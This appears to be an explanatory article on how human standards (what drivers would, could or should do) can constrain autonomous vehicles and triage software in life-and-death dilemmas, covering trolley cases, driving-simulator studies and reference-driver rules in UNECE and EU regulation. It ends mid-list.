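# Using human decision standards to constrain autonomous algorithms in life-and-death dilemmas

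## What is a hard case, and what is a human standard for it?

Autonomous machines, from driverless cars to software that ranks casualties for treatment, will sometimes have to act when every possible action leaves someone hurt. For example, two people might step out from behind a parked lorry, too close for a driverless car to stop in time, when the car can avoid them only by swerving into a cyclist. Or a medic might have two casualties who are both bleeding to death, where treating either one takes longer than the other has left to live. Software that ranks the casualties for the medic has to put one of them second.

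People faced both situations long before machines did, so designers and regulators have looked to human conduct for guidance. A human decision standard is a description of human conduct used as a limit or benchmark for what a machine may do. It can describe how people behave in such moments, what a capable person could manage, or what a person ought to do. The choice matters a great deal because these often differ.

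### What makes a case hard

A hard case, or dilemma, is one in which every option carries serious harm or risk to someone and reasonable people disagree about which to choose. Harm alone does not make a case hard. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined a doctor about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive who each need only a fifth of that dose to survive. Someone dies either way, but Foot expected people to agree that the doctor should save the five. The medic with two casualties has no such difference in numbers to guide the choice.

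DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme called In the Moment to study decisions of this kind, with medical triage (sorting patients by priority when care cannot reach all of them in time) as its test case. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines difficult decisions as those where "trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists", and where uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values add to the difficulty. A later description from DARPA (2025) mentions only decisions "where experts often disagree". This more modest description is the better one to build on, because anyone can check whether experts disagree by asking them, whereas the claim that no right answer exists is contested in moral philosophy.

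Most driving decisions are not hard in this sense. We don't need a theory to know that a car should stop at a red light. Some writers doubt that cars will face real dilemmas at all. Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the best available emergency stop resolves them.

### The trolley cases

The stock examples in this field come from an argument about abortion. *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) recounts that Foot wanted to know whether a doctor may take the life of a foetus as a side effect of saving the mother, and used simpler cases to test the principle.

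In one of them, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who faces rioters holding five hostages and can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The choice is again between five lives and one, but most people are appalled at the idea of framing the man.

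Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) moves the choice from the driver, who has fainted, to a bystander who can switch the trolley onto the side track. A bystander who does nothing only fails to save the five people, whereas a driver who does nothing drives into them. Thomson still thought the bystander may throw the switch. In another version, you are on a footbridge above the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

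Philosophers still argue about why the verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases differ. The main explanations include rights and the distinction between killing and letting die. The verdicts matter to a designer even without an agreed explanation, because a program that only minimizes deaths would push the man off the bridge.

In Thomson, everyone agreed that the driver *may* turn the trolley, but only some thought the driver *must*. If turning is only permitted, two drivers can choose differently and neither does wrong. A program with a fixed response makes the same permitted choice every time, so whoever writes it has to settle a question that ordinary morality may leave open.

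### Deciding in advance

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls an example that the philosopher Frances Kamm published in 1996. Someone must program a self-driving ambulance either always to put speed to the hospital first, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to put speed first. The programmer makes this choice before any patient is on board.

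Noah Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, applied this point to cars. Goodall concluded that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash sometimes, that what the software does before certain crashes will have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, compared the person who writes such software with a driver in a crash and with the person at the switch in the trolley problem. The table summarizes the comparison.

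| | Driver in a crash | Person in a trolley case | People who write the crash software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One person, physically involved | One person, involved or looking on | Engineers, lawyers, officials and others together |
| When | In the instant of acting | With a chance to think ahead | Long before, under no time pressure |
| Information | Sparse, through the senses | Complete | Plentiful sensor data, with gaps and errors |
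| Outcome | Largely uncertain | Certain | Uncertain, but open to estimates of probability |
| People at risk | Particular individuals | Faceless figures | Potentially anyone |
| Reach | One event | One story | Every vehicle that runs the software |

Blame is the first thing that changes when the decision moves from a driver to an engineer. In March 2015 a bus driver on the Franschhoek mountain pass in South Africa swerved to avoid two cyclists at a sharp corner. The bus overturned and three passengers died. Police talked of a charge of culpable homicide. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* contrasts the driver, who had a fraction of a second, with engineers, who have hours in the safety of an office and cannot say they acted on instinct. The German transport ministry's ethics commission, whose 2017 rules Schäffner quotes, drew a different lesson from the same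 contrast. It held that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A court can reach that judgement afterwards, after considering all the special circumstances, but programmers cannot turn it into a general rule beforehand.

The distinction between acting and standing by also weakens when software drives. A human driver who stays in lane has, in one sense, done nothing. Schäffner argues that this isn't true of software, because someone wrote the instruction to stay in lane, just as they would have written one to swerve.

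Scale also matters. Suppose two identical cars approach each other on a narrow road, and the software in each sacrifices its own passengers to spare the other car's. Both swerve into a wall, although only one needed to. Coordination would solve this problem, but scale makes a difference even when the cars never meet. In an example from Thoma (2021), *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team saves one person for certain. At Accident 2 it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at Accident 2, yet Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in a coordinator who prefers the certain rescue.

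Now a designer has to fix the same choice for 100 such occasions, all independent. Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average. The second policy saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, and Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5 per cent (the binomial distribution gives about 0.04 per cent). The caution that looked reasonable in a single emergency would therefore almost certainly lead to more deaths over all 100.

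So a designer may have to choose between copying what thoughtful people do one case at a time and getting the total that they would want. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine may stand in for its individual user, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines, and the two roles call for different attitudes to risk. Thoma leaves open which is right and suspects that it varies with the context. It surely depends partly on the number of repetitions. With three occasions instead of a hundred, the risky policy does worse one time in eight. The argument is therefore much stronger for the small risks of everyday driving than for freak crashes, because the everyday risks recur constantly.

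### Would, could and should

The phrase "do what a human does" can mean at least three different standards. Dividing them this way helps organize the question, but it is not an established doctrine.

The *would standard* is a limit based on how people actually behave in the situation, which researchers can study by watching people or putting them in a simulator. The *could standard* is a limit based on what a capable, attentive person could do in the time available, given reaction times, braking distances and skill. Regulators' version of it for cars is the competent and careful driver. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) illustrates what is needed to test a vehicle against that phrase: a list of behaviours the vehicle must exhibit, a measurement for each, and a threshold that someone has to justify. The *should standard* is a limit based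 on what a person ought to do, according to moral argument or law.

Science Focus describes a car with one passenger rounding a steep corner as it climbs a narrow mountain road. Two children on bicycles are coming down the wrong side of the road, straight toward the car, and a heavy truck fills the other lane. The car can head for the truck or go over the edge, and either would probably kill the passenger and save the children. If it tries to stop instead, the children will ride into it and may die.

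A driver in this situation may react without really deciding. One driver may well flinch away from the truck, the largest object in view, without noticing the children. Another might swerve to save the children without noticing the drop.

Suppose the car is doing 40 km/h when the children come into view 40 metres away, approaching at 25 km/h. An attentive driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 11 metres during the reaction and 9 while braking, and stops after about 2.6 seconds. By then the children have covered 18 metres and are 2 metres from the bumper. A capable driver could therefore have stopped the car in its own lane before the collision, so the could standard requires that. It doesn't require a more sophisticated response, because there was no time for one.

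People disagree about what the driver should do. Someone who judges acts by their results will say the car should leave the road, because two children outweigh one passenger. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person deliberately for the sake of others will say it should brake and stay in lane. On the first view, each of the three standards leads to a different action. Reflex sends the car towards the children, the capable driver stops, and the moral driver goes over the edge.

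### Limits and models

A standard can work as a constraint or as a target, and the difference matters as much as the choice of standard. A constraint removes some manoeuvres from the set *A* still open to the car, leaving a permitted set *P*. The software then picks from *P* by some other rule, such as the lowest expected harm (the probability that a person is hit or injured, multiplied by the severity of the injury). With a target, the software imitates human choices to select the manoeuvre itself.

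The German commission's ban on "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or gender is a constraint. It rules out the cyclist's age as a reason for the car to hit the cyclist, but doesn't determine whether the car should do so. DARPA's In the Moment uses a target instead, an idea taken from medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Since there is no true outline, researchers check over many trials whether the algorithm's outline falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. DARPA planned to do the same with triage decisions.

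The same human data can serve as a model to imitate or as a constraint. Suppose a hundred trusted medics see the same two casualties, and sixty treat A first while forty treat B first. Software that copies the majority would treat A first every time, turning a 60–40 split into 100–0. If it instead reproduced the split, it would choose A at random six times out of ten, and identical patients would get different treatment. Used as a constraint, the data rule out only what none of the medics did, such as walking away from both casualties, and leave open which one to treat first.

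The weakness of targets is that people are not always worth copying. Schäffner notes that it is odd to replace human drivers because they cause too many accidents and then train the replacement on human driving. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), a study of people driving a virtual car, offers its description of their choices as a basis for an algorithm, but also warns that mimicking people to win customers may be a naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring what is right from what people do. It is easy to make the same inference from survey data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that researchers who find that people strongly prefer to spare more lives may then treat sparing more lives as the "right" decision when they test a machine.

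Constraints can fail differently, by ruling out every option. "Never steer at a person" and "never run into a person you could have steered around" both sound reasonable, but together they leave *P* empty for the car with two pedestrians in front and a cyclist to the side. Since every option in a hard case harms or endangers someone, a designer who relies on constraints has to rank them or word them so that they always permit at least one manoeuvre.

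### Higher, equal or lower

Science Focus describes three views on how demanding the standard should be. Some people hold machines to a higher moral standard than human drivers, because software doesn't panic and has more processing power. Others would accept a lower standard, because sensors cannot reliably tell a child from an adult, or because only a conscious being can act ethically. A third group wants the same standard for both. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one set of experts wanted automated vehicles, among other things, to behave like a predictable "good driver", which is close to this last view.

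The public seems to lean towards the higher standard. Schäffner cites surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people judged a human driver and an automated car differently even when both resolved the dilemma the same way, and suggests that people expect more of machines. The three views can be compatible, though, because they can apply to different abilities. Someone can consistently demand that a car brake faster than any human and still trust its software less than a human to decide whom to hit.

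The equal standard also has a problem, because human rules about harming rest on rights and duties, and Linda Eggert observes in *Autonomised harming* that artificial agents have neither. It is unclear what it would mean for a car to have the same duty as a driver. Schäffner treats crash algorithms as human decisions from start to finish, which suggests that the duties fall on the people who write and approve the software. If so, the relevant human comparison would be a group of professionals with months to think rather than a frightened driver with half a second to act, and it would be strange to ask no more of the professionals than of the driver.

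## What would human drivers do?

Researchers cannot stage real crashes to see whom drivers would hit. Recorders in crashed cars can show whether the driver braked or steered, but not whether the driver had noticed a person on the other side of the road. Most evidence of what drivers would do therefore comes from simulators and virtual reality (VR). Researchers often prefer these to written dilemmas. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) points out that the wording of a written dilemma can strongly affect people's answers.

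### A choice of two lanes

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Fog hid the road ahead until an obstacle appeared in each lane, or sometimes in only one. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, but they couldn't brake. They had four seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and one second in another.

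The researchers wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could describe these choices. They used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling choices between two options. If the obstacles are A and B, with values *v*(A) and *v*(B), the model is

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*(A) − *v*(B)))

The probability is 50 per cent when A and B have equal values, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's value rises above B's. This description omits two terms that account for the car's starting lane and a general preference for left or right. The fitting procedure finds the values that make the observed choices most likely. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the fitted values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so the model gives a 65.5 per cent chance that a driver spares the boy rather than the man.

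Sütfeld and colleagues compared this scale with two alternatives. One had a separate number for every pair of obstacles, so it could describe people who prefer a goat to a boar, a boar to a deer and a deer to a goat. The other had only one value for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit it.

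| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct with 4 seconds | Correct with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| A value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| A value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The category model predicted choices about as well as the model with individual values, using a third of the numbers. Knowing whether the person in the road was a child or an adult barely improved the predictions. Most of the accuracy comes from easy cases, such as a person against an animal. The experiment had only about six choices for each pair of obstacles at each speed, too few to show much about how participants rank different people. The scale gave men a slightly higher value than women, although participants hit the man in four of the five direct comparisons. The researchers also excluded three participants whose choices mostly contradicted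 the model, which slightly inflates the accuracy.

The "value of life" numbers measure how consistently people chose to spare one obstacle over another, not how much more they cared about it, so the name is misleading. If every participant spared a man rather than a goat, the gap between the two values would be enormous, even if each participant thought the man only slightly more important. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that such scales could help a car decide between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person. To do that, the car would have to multiply each value by a probability, which isn't valid for numbers that only measure consistency. The experiment also didn't vary the probability of a collision.

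### One second instead of four

The trials with an empty lane show how often people made a mistake. Participants hit the only obstacle on the road 2.8 per cent of the time when they had four seconds to respond, and 12 per cent when they had one. The range of the fitted values also halved with the shorter time limit.

Participants changed lanes slightly more often in the one-second trials, and their mild tendency to stay in the starting lane disappeared, so they weren't just too slow to press a key. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether the short deadline changed people's preferences or only made them hit the wrong key. A rough calculation favours the second explanation. If people had the same preferences with one second as with four, but hit the wrong key 12 per cent of the time, the category model's accuracy would have fallen from 91 to about 83 per cent, close to the actual figure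 of about 81 per cent.

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) report a similar effect in a later experiment that used only human victims. They gave 93 people either about four seconds or less than two to decide. The shorter deadline weakened the preference for sparing the young over the old, again without making people more likely to stay in their lane. Even these deadlines are generous, because participants, unlike real drivers, knew that a choice was coming.

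### More lives, younger lives and one's own life

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) appear to describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Both report testing 216 people and analysing data from 189, and their counts of men and women and average age (24.32 years) also match. The virtual car moved at a constant 36 km/h, and participants had four seconds to choose a lane.

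In about 95 per cent of choices, drivers sacrificed one person to spare a group of two, four or six. When the one person was standing on the pavement, roughly 90 per cent still steered at that person to spare the group in the road. About 90 per cent spared a child rather than an adult, and 72 per cent spared an adult rather than an elderly man.

In another set of trials, participants could save a group only by driving into a chasm. About 52 per cent did so for two people, and roughly 70 per cent did so for five or more. Bergmann and colleagues found that 39 per cent of participants sacrificed themselves every time and 20 per cent never did. Another 17 per cent did so only if the group was large enough, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

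We can't conclude that most drivers would die for two strangers, because participants risked nothing by going over a virtual cliff. Some also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, which gave them a reason other than selfishness to drive into the group. Other experiments have had different results. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, includes a driving study that found no self-sacrifice among its 15 participants.

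The word "utilitarianism" in the first paper's title is also too strong. Utilitarianism judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, but Bergmann and colleagues note that theories based on duties and rights permit most of the same choices. They add that the German ethics commission rejects several of these patterns. Besides the ban on distinctions by age, its rules forbid sacrificing people who did not create the traffic risk, such as someone on the pavement.

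### Brakes and steering wheels

None of these virtual cars had a working brake. This is a serious omission, because braking seems to be the first thing most drivers try.

Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, put 16 experienced drivers in a full-sized car surrounded by screens. After at least ten minutes of ordinary driving, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane. Barriers or barrels were to the right and the bus was to the left. Fourteen drivers pressed the brake, which the researchers had set to fail at that moment. Nine steered left towards the bus, three steered right and four didn't swerve.

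None of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice. The researchers suspect that some never noticed the bus because all their attention was on the truck. If so, steering left isn't evidence of how those drivers valued the children on board.

In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) separated concern for the bus from a habit of steering one way by giving 31 students several versions of the same scene, again without brakes, and swapping the positions of the bus and the truck. About 80 per cent of responses avoided the bus when the truck pulled out and the bus stayed in the left lane, but only 40 per cent did when the bus pulled out and avoiding it meant steering left into the truck. Participants steered right about twice as often as left overall, so much of the apparent concern for the bus was probably a preference for the right-hand side. That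 preference may not be general, since most of Pradhan's drivers went left.

*Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 drivers in a simulator at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). The screens went black several times to imitate a driver repeatedly glancing at something inside the car. Then five pedestrians appeared out of the fog, two seconds ahead. For half of the drivers, there was also one pedestrian to the left. Only seven of these 16 drivers steered left and hit the one person instead of the five.

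We can't infer much about drivers' values from the seven who hit one person, although this result might suggest that drivers care less about numbers than the VR studies imply. Six of the other 16 drivers hit the five pedestrians even though there was nobody to their left. Presumably none of them preferred to run over five people when they could have hit no one. They just didn't get out of the way in time. Eye tracking showed no increase in glances to the sides once the pedestrians appeared, so some drivers may never have seen the empty lane.

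### What people say and what they do

Pradhan and colleagues showed their drivers a video of the scene afterwards and asked for the most ethical response. Eleven of the 16 chose one that spared the bus, but only seven had spared it when driving. Six drivers who had steered at the bus now said that sparing it was right, and two who had spared it now chose a response that did not. With so few people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

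Samuel and colleagues asked their drivers how far they agreed that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. Among drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, those who hit five gave an average answer of 4.0 out of 5, and those who hit one gave 4.43. This difference could also be due to chance, but both groups agreed with the principle. The drivers' stated views therefore do little to predict whether they hit one pedestrian or five.

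Some dilemmas show a gap in the other direction. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment on the footbridge case in which 20 per cent of readers judged it acceptable to push the man and 10 per cent said they would push him. In a VR version, 70 per cent of participants pushed him. The gap was much smaller in another comparison in the review, where 43 per cent pushed in VR and 31 per cent chose to push in a text version.

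When people have enough time to choose between two lanes, the gap between what they say they would do and what they do almost disappears. Sütfeld and colleagues compared text on an ordinary screen, with no time limit, with a VR drive that allowed four seconds. Participants spared children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent of the time, whatever the format. So people seem to do roughly what they say when they have four seconds and two arrow keys, but many can't when they have two seconds and a steering wheel. Surveys are therefore a better guide to what drivers want than to what they will manage to do.

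### Should a machine copy any of this?

One reason to copy human drivers is that other people already know how to share a road with them. A cyclist next to a car relies on it not to swerve suddenly, and a pedestrian who steps out expects it to brake. A car that attempts a cleverer but unexpected manoeuvre might hit a person who was jumping out of its way. Familiar behaviour may also be easier for the public to accept.

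Copying human decisions also lets a designer avoid claiming to know the right answer. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, point out that philosophers haven't agreed on a moral theory and the leading ones have awkward results. A car that only minimized harm might aim at a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive.

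The argument from predictability is good, but it mostly supports braking. It gives little support to copying a driver's choice of victim, because the people in danger can't predict that choice. Pradhan's drivers, for example, went three different ways in the same situation.

The main objection comes from Keeling (2017), whose commentary, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, has the same title as the study it criticizes. Keeling argues that what people do in a crash does not establish what a car ought to do, and sees no reason for designers, who have time to think, to start from snap judgements when they could start from a well-developed moral theory.

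In their reply, Sütfeld and colleagues deny that they want cars to copy people "unreflectively". They note that choices made in four seconds were highly consistent, and that a designer can remove any factor the law forbids, such as age, from the fitted model. They think the data can supply starting values for an algorithm, help designers choose when moral theories conflict, and reveal where a rule clashes with public intuitions. They also expect the data to highlight things moral theories neglect, such as the value of animals.

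This reply makes copying human behaviour safer, but most of Keeling's point still stands. Consistent choices aren't random, but they can still be wrong. And if a designer removes age because the law forbids using it, the law has settled whether age should count. Human behaviour is then one piece of evidence about what the software should do, and designers need some other basis for deciding which parts of it to keep.

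A designer shouldn't build human drivers' mistakes into the software. Software that reproduced the one-second choices would hit an obstacle about one time in eight when the next lane was empty. Software trained on Wang's students might learn to steer right as if that were a moral preference.

One reasonable rule is to copy a pattern in drivers' choices only if it persists when they have more time and when the experimenter swaps left and right, and if they still endorse it afterwards. The tendency to steer right fails this test, but sparing people rather than animals or objects does well, and few people would object to it. Goodall, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, doubts that forced choices will be common in traffic and thinks the point of such studies is to learn how much people value different objects.

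Filtering for preferences that stay stable when people have time to think isn't enough by itself. The preference for children over the elderly passes this filter, but it is still one of the most disputed things a car could copy. The same is true of sparing the larger group, at least when it means driving onto a pavement. A designer who wants to build in either preference needs a moral argument for it as well as evidence that people share it.

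Braking in lane is easier to defend, because almost every driver tries it and other road users expect it. Designers can also learn from drivers' regrets. Six of Pradhan's 16 drivers wished they had responded differently. Most of those six wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention, both of which an autonomous car can do without ranking the people at risk.

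## What could a careful and competent driver have done?

A regulator who wants a human benchmark without human mistakes can imagine a driver who is always sober and alert, and work out which crashes that driver would have avoided. A reference driver model uses equations to calculate when an attentive driver would start braking, how hard, and whether that would prevent a crash, given the positions and speeds of the vehicles in a dangerous moment. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, regulators expect an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, to avoid it too.

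### From the first sign of danger to full braking

UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes international vehicle rules, put two such models into its Regulation 157. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The models apply to three emergencies: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves aside and exposes an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

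In the first model of a cut-in, the simulated driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because all cars wander a little within their lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds.

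Suppose the automated car is doing 110 km/h and the other car 60 km/h, so the gap between them closes at 50 km/h.

| Stage | Time | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 10.4 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 7.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.5 s | 8.9 m |

The total is about 33 metres. If the gap is longer than that when the other car leaves its normal wandering zone, the simulated driver avoids the crash and so must the machine. If it is shorter, the crash counts as unavoidable by human standards. For a closing speed *v*, a delay *ρ* before braking starts, a build-up time *τ* and a maximum deceleration *b*, the distance needed is approximately

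*d* = *v*(*ρ* + *τ*/2) + *v*²/(2*b*)

The build-up time is halved because brakes that strengthen steadily do about half their work on the way up.

The second model describes a driver who anticipates trouble. It compares how long the other car would take to drift into the automated car's path with how long the automated car would take to get past it. If the drift would take less time, the model scores the danger of the gap from 0 to 1, and the driver brakes in proportion, gently at first and at up to 6 metres per second squared if a collision is close.

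For example, the automated car might be doing 90 km/h, with another car 60 metres ahead in the next lane doing 72 km/h. The other car is 1.5 metres to the side and drifting closer at 15 centimetres per second. It would drift across in 10 seconds, before the automated car could get past, which takes about 14 seconds, so this counts as a risk in the model. At these speeds, the danger score is 0 when the other car is more than 72 metres ahead and 1 when it is less than 44 metres ahead. At 60 metres the score is 0.44, so the model brakes at 0.44 × 4 = 1.8 metres per second squared. The first model would do nothing, because the cars are still 12 seconds from colliding.

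Neither model includes steering, so a crash counts as unavoidable even if a skilled driver could have steered around it. Regulation 157, however, allows the automated car itself to swerve under certain conditions.

### Are the models any good?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. The data came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars over two years. In each case, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the scene, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

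The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the first model, because the sample contains only events in which the human driver avoided a crash. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were closer to average drivers than to careful and competent ones. A model of a careful and competent driver should therefore do at least as well as they did.

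All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The first model waits 1.15 seconds before braking, however fast the danger develops, but research on rear-end crashes suggests that people react sooner in more urgent situations. A machine that only had to match this model could hit cars that ordinary young drivers had avoided.

The second model makes the opposite kind of mistake. It might start braking at a harmless wobble, and so have already slowed down when the other car actually cuts in a second later. The crash would then count as avoidable even though no human driver would have avoided it. That is unfair to the manufacturer, but less dangerous than excusing a crash that people can prevent.

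Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON's reaction time varies with how quickly the other road user's behaviour departs from what a driver would expect, which should help with the problem that Olleja and colleagues found. A human driver can be this attentive at any given moment, but nobody is all year, so a standard based on what a driver could have done can be well above average without requiring superhuman reflexes.

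### A pedestrian at 18 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry. A human driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 10.4 metres before braking. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared takes another 12.7 metres, so the driver needs about 23 metres to stop. A machine with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs about 15.5 metres.

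If the pedestrian is 18 metres away, the machine stops with 2.5 metres to spare. The human driver has only 7.6 metres left to brake in and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h.

These figures are illustrative, and the result for the human is sensitive to them. The example assumes that the driver needs no time to judge the risk and reaches full braking instantly. With all the delays in Regulation 157's first model, the driver would need 33 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at over 49 km/h, having barely begun to brake. The machine would still stop if its brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up, but with only half a metre to spare.

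Regulation 157 doesn't go so far as to excuse a machine that hits the pedestrian whenever a careful human would have done so too. It says that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards. It also uses the human driver as a standard only where it sets no specific requirement, such as the formula it gives for an ordinary cut-in.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), base the line on the machine's abilities. They assume a delay *ρ* of 0.1 seconds, a build-up time *τ* of 0.3 seconds and a maximum deceleration *β* of 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

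*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

This is the earlier distance formula divided by speed. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, it gives 1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or a gap of 19.5 metres.

This isn't directly comparable with the simulated human's 33 metres, because the two gaps are measured at different moments. The EU measures the gap when the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, and applies the rule only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A car of ordinary width drifting sideways at 1 metre per second reaches that point about 0.8 seconds after the human's gap is measured, and by then the 33 metres has shrunk to about 22. The machine's limit is still stricter, even though the EU assumes weaker brakes.

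The EU's rules for pedestrians are stricter too. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at normal walking speed. If something hides the pedestrian, as the lorry does here, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The human driver in the example slows by only 18 km/h, so a vehicle that only matched this driver would fail the requirement.

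Even a technical limit can contain a moral judgement. When a car cuts in front of a bus with standing passengers, the EU assumes the bus will brake at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared, since harder braking could throw people to the floor. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the assumed limit goes back up to 6. The EU therefore accepts a greater risk of injury to the passengers when the person in front of the bus isn't protected by a car.

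The strictest rule applies to cars that park themselves. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires them to avoid every collision in their direction of travel. No reaction time could guarantee this at high speed, but the rules limit these cars to 30 km/h, and the manufacturer can choose a lower speed. With the EU's standard figures, a car needs 7.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h, so the collisions it can avoid depend on the speed its manufacturer allows.

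### Competent and careful in law

Most new rules express the human benchmark in words instead of equations. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is to become UN Regulation 185 and has a companion global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among its supporters.

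Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only as a "general concept". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft of the companion regulation used almost the same benchmark and also required the system to be free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads.

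The phrase "careful and competent driver" leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. Draft guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the phrase. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviours, or both, with neither presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different definitions of the driver. This is reasonable while the existing models have the faults that Olleja and colleagues found, but it makes an approval only as demanding as the definition the manufacturer chose and the authority accepted.

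Britain has debated the level of the benchmark more openly. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June 2026, recounts the history. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards. An automated vehicle could be as safe as:

- a competent and careful human driver;
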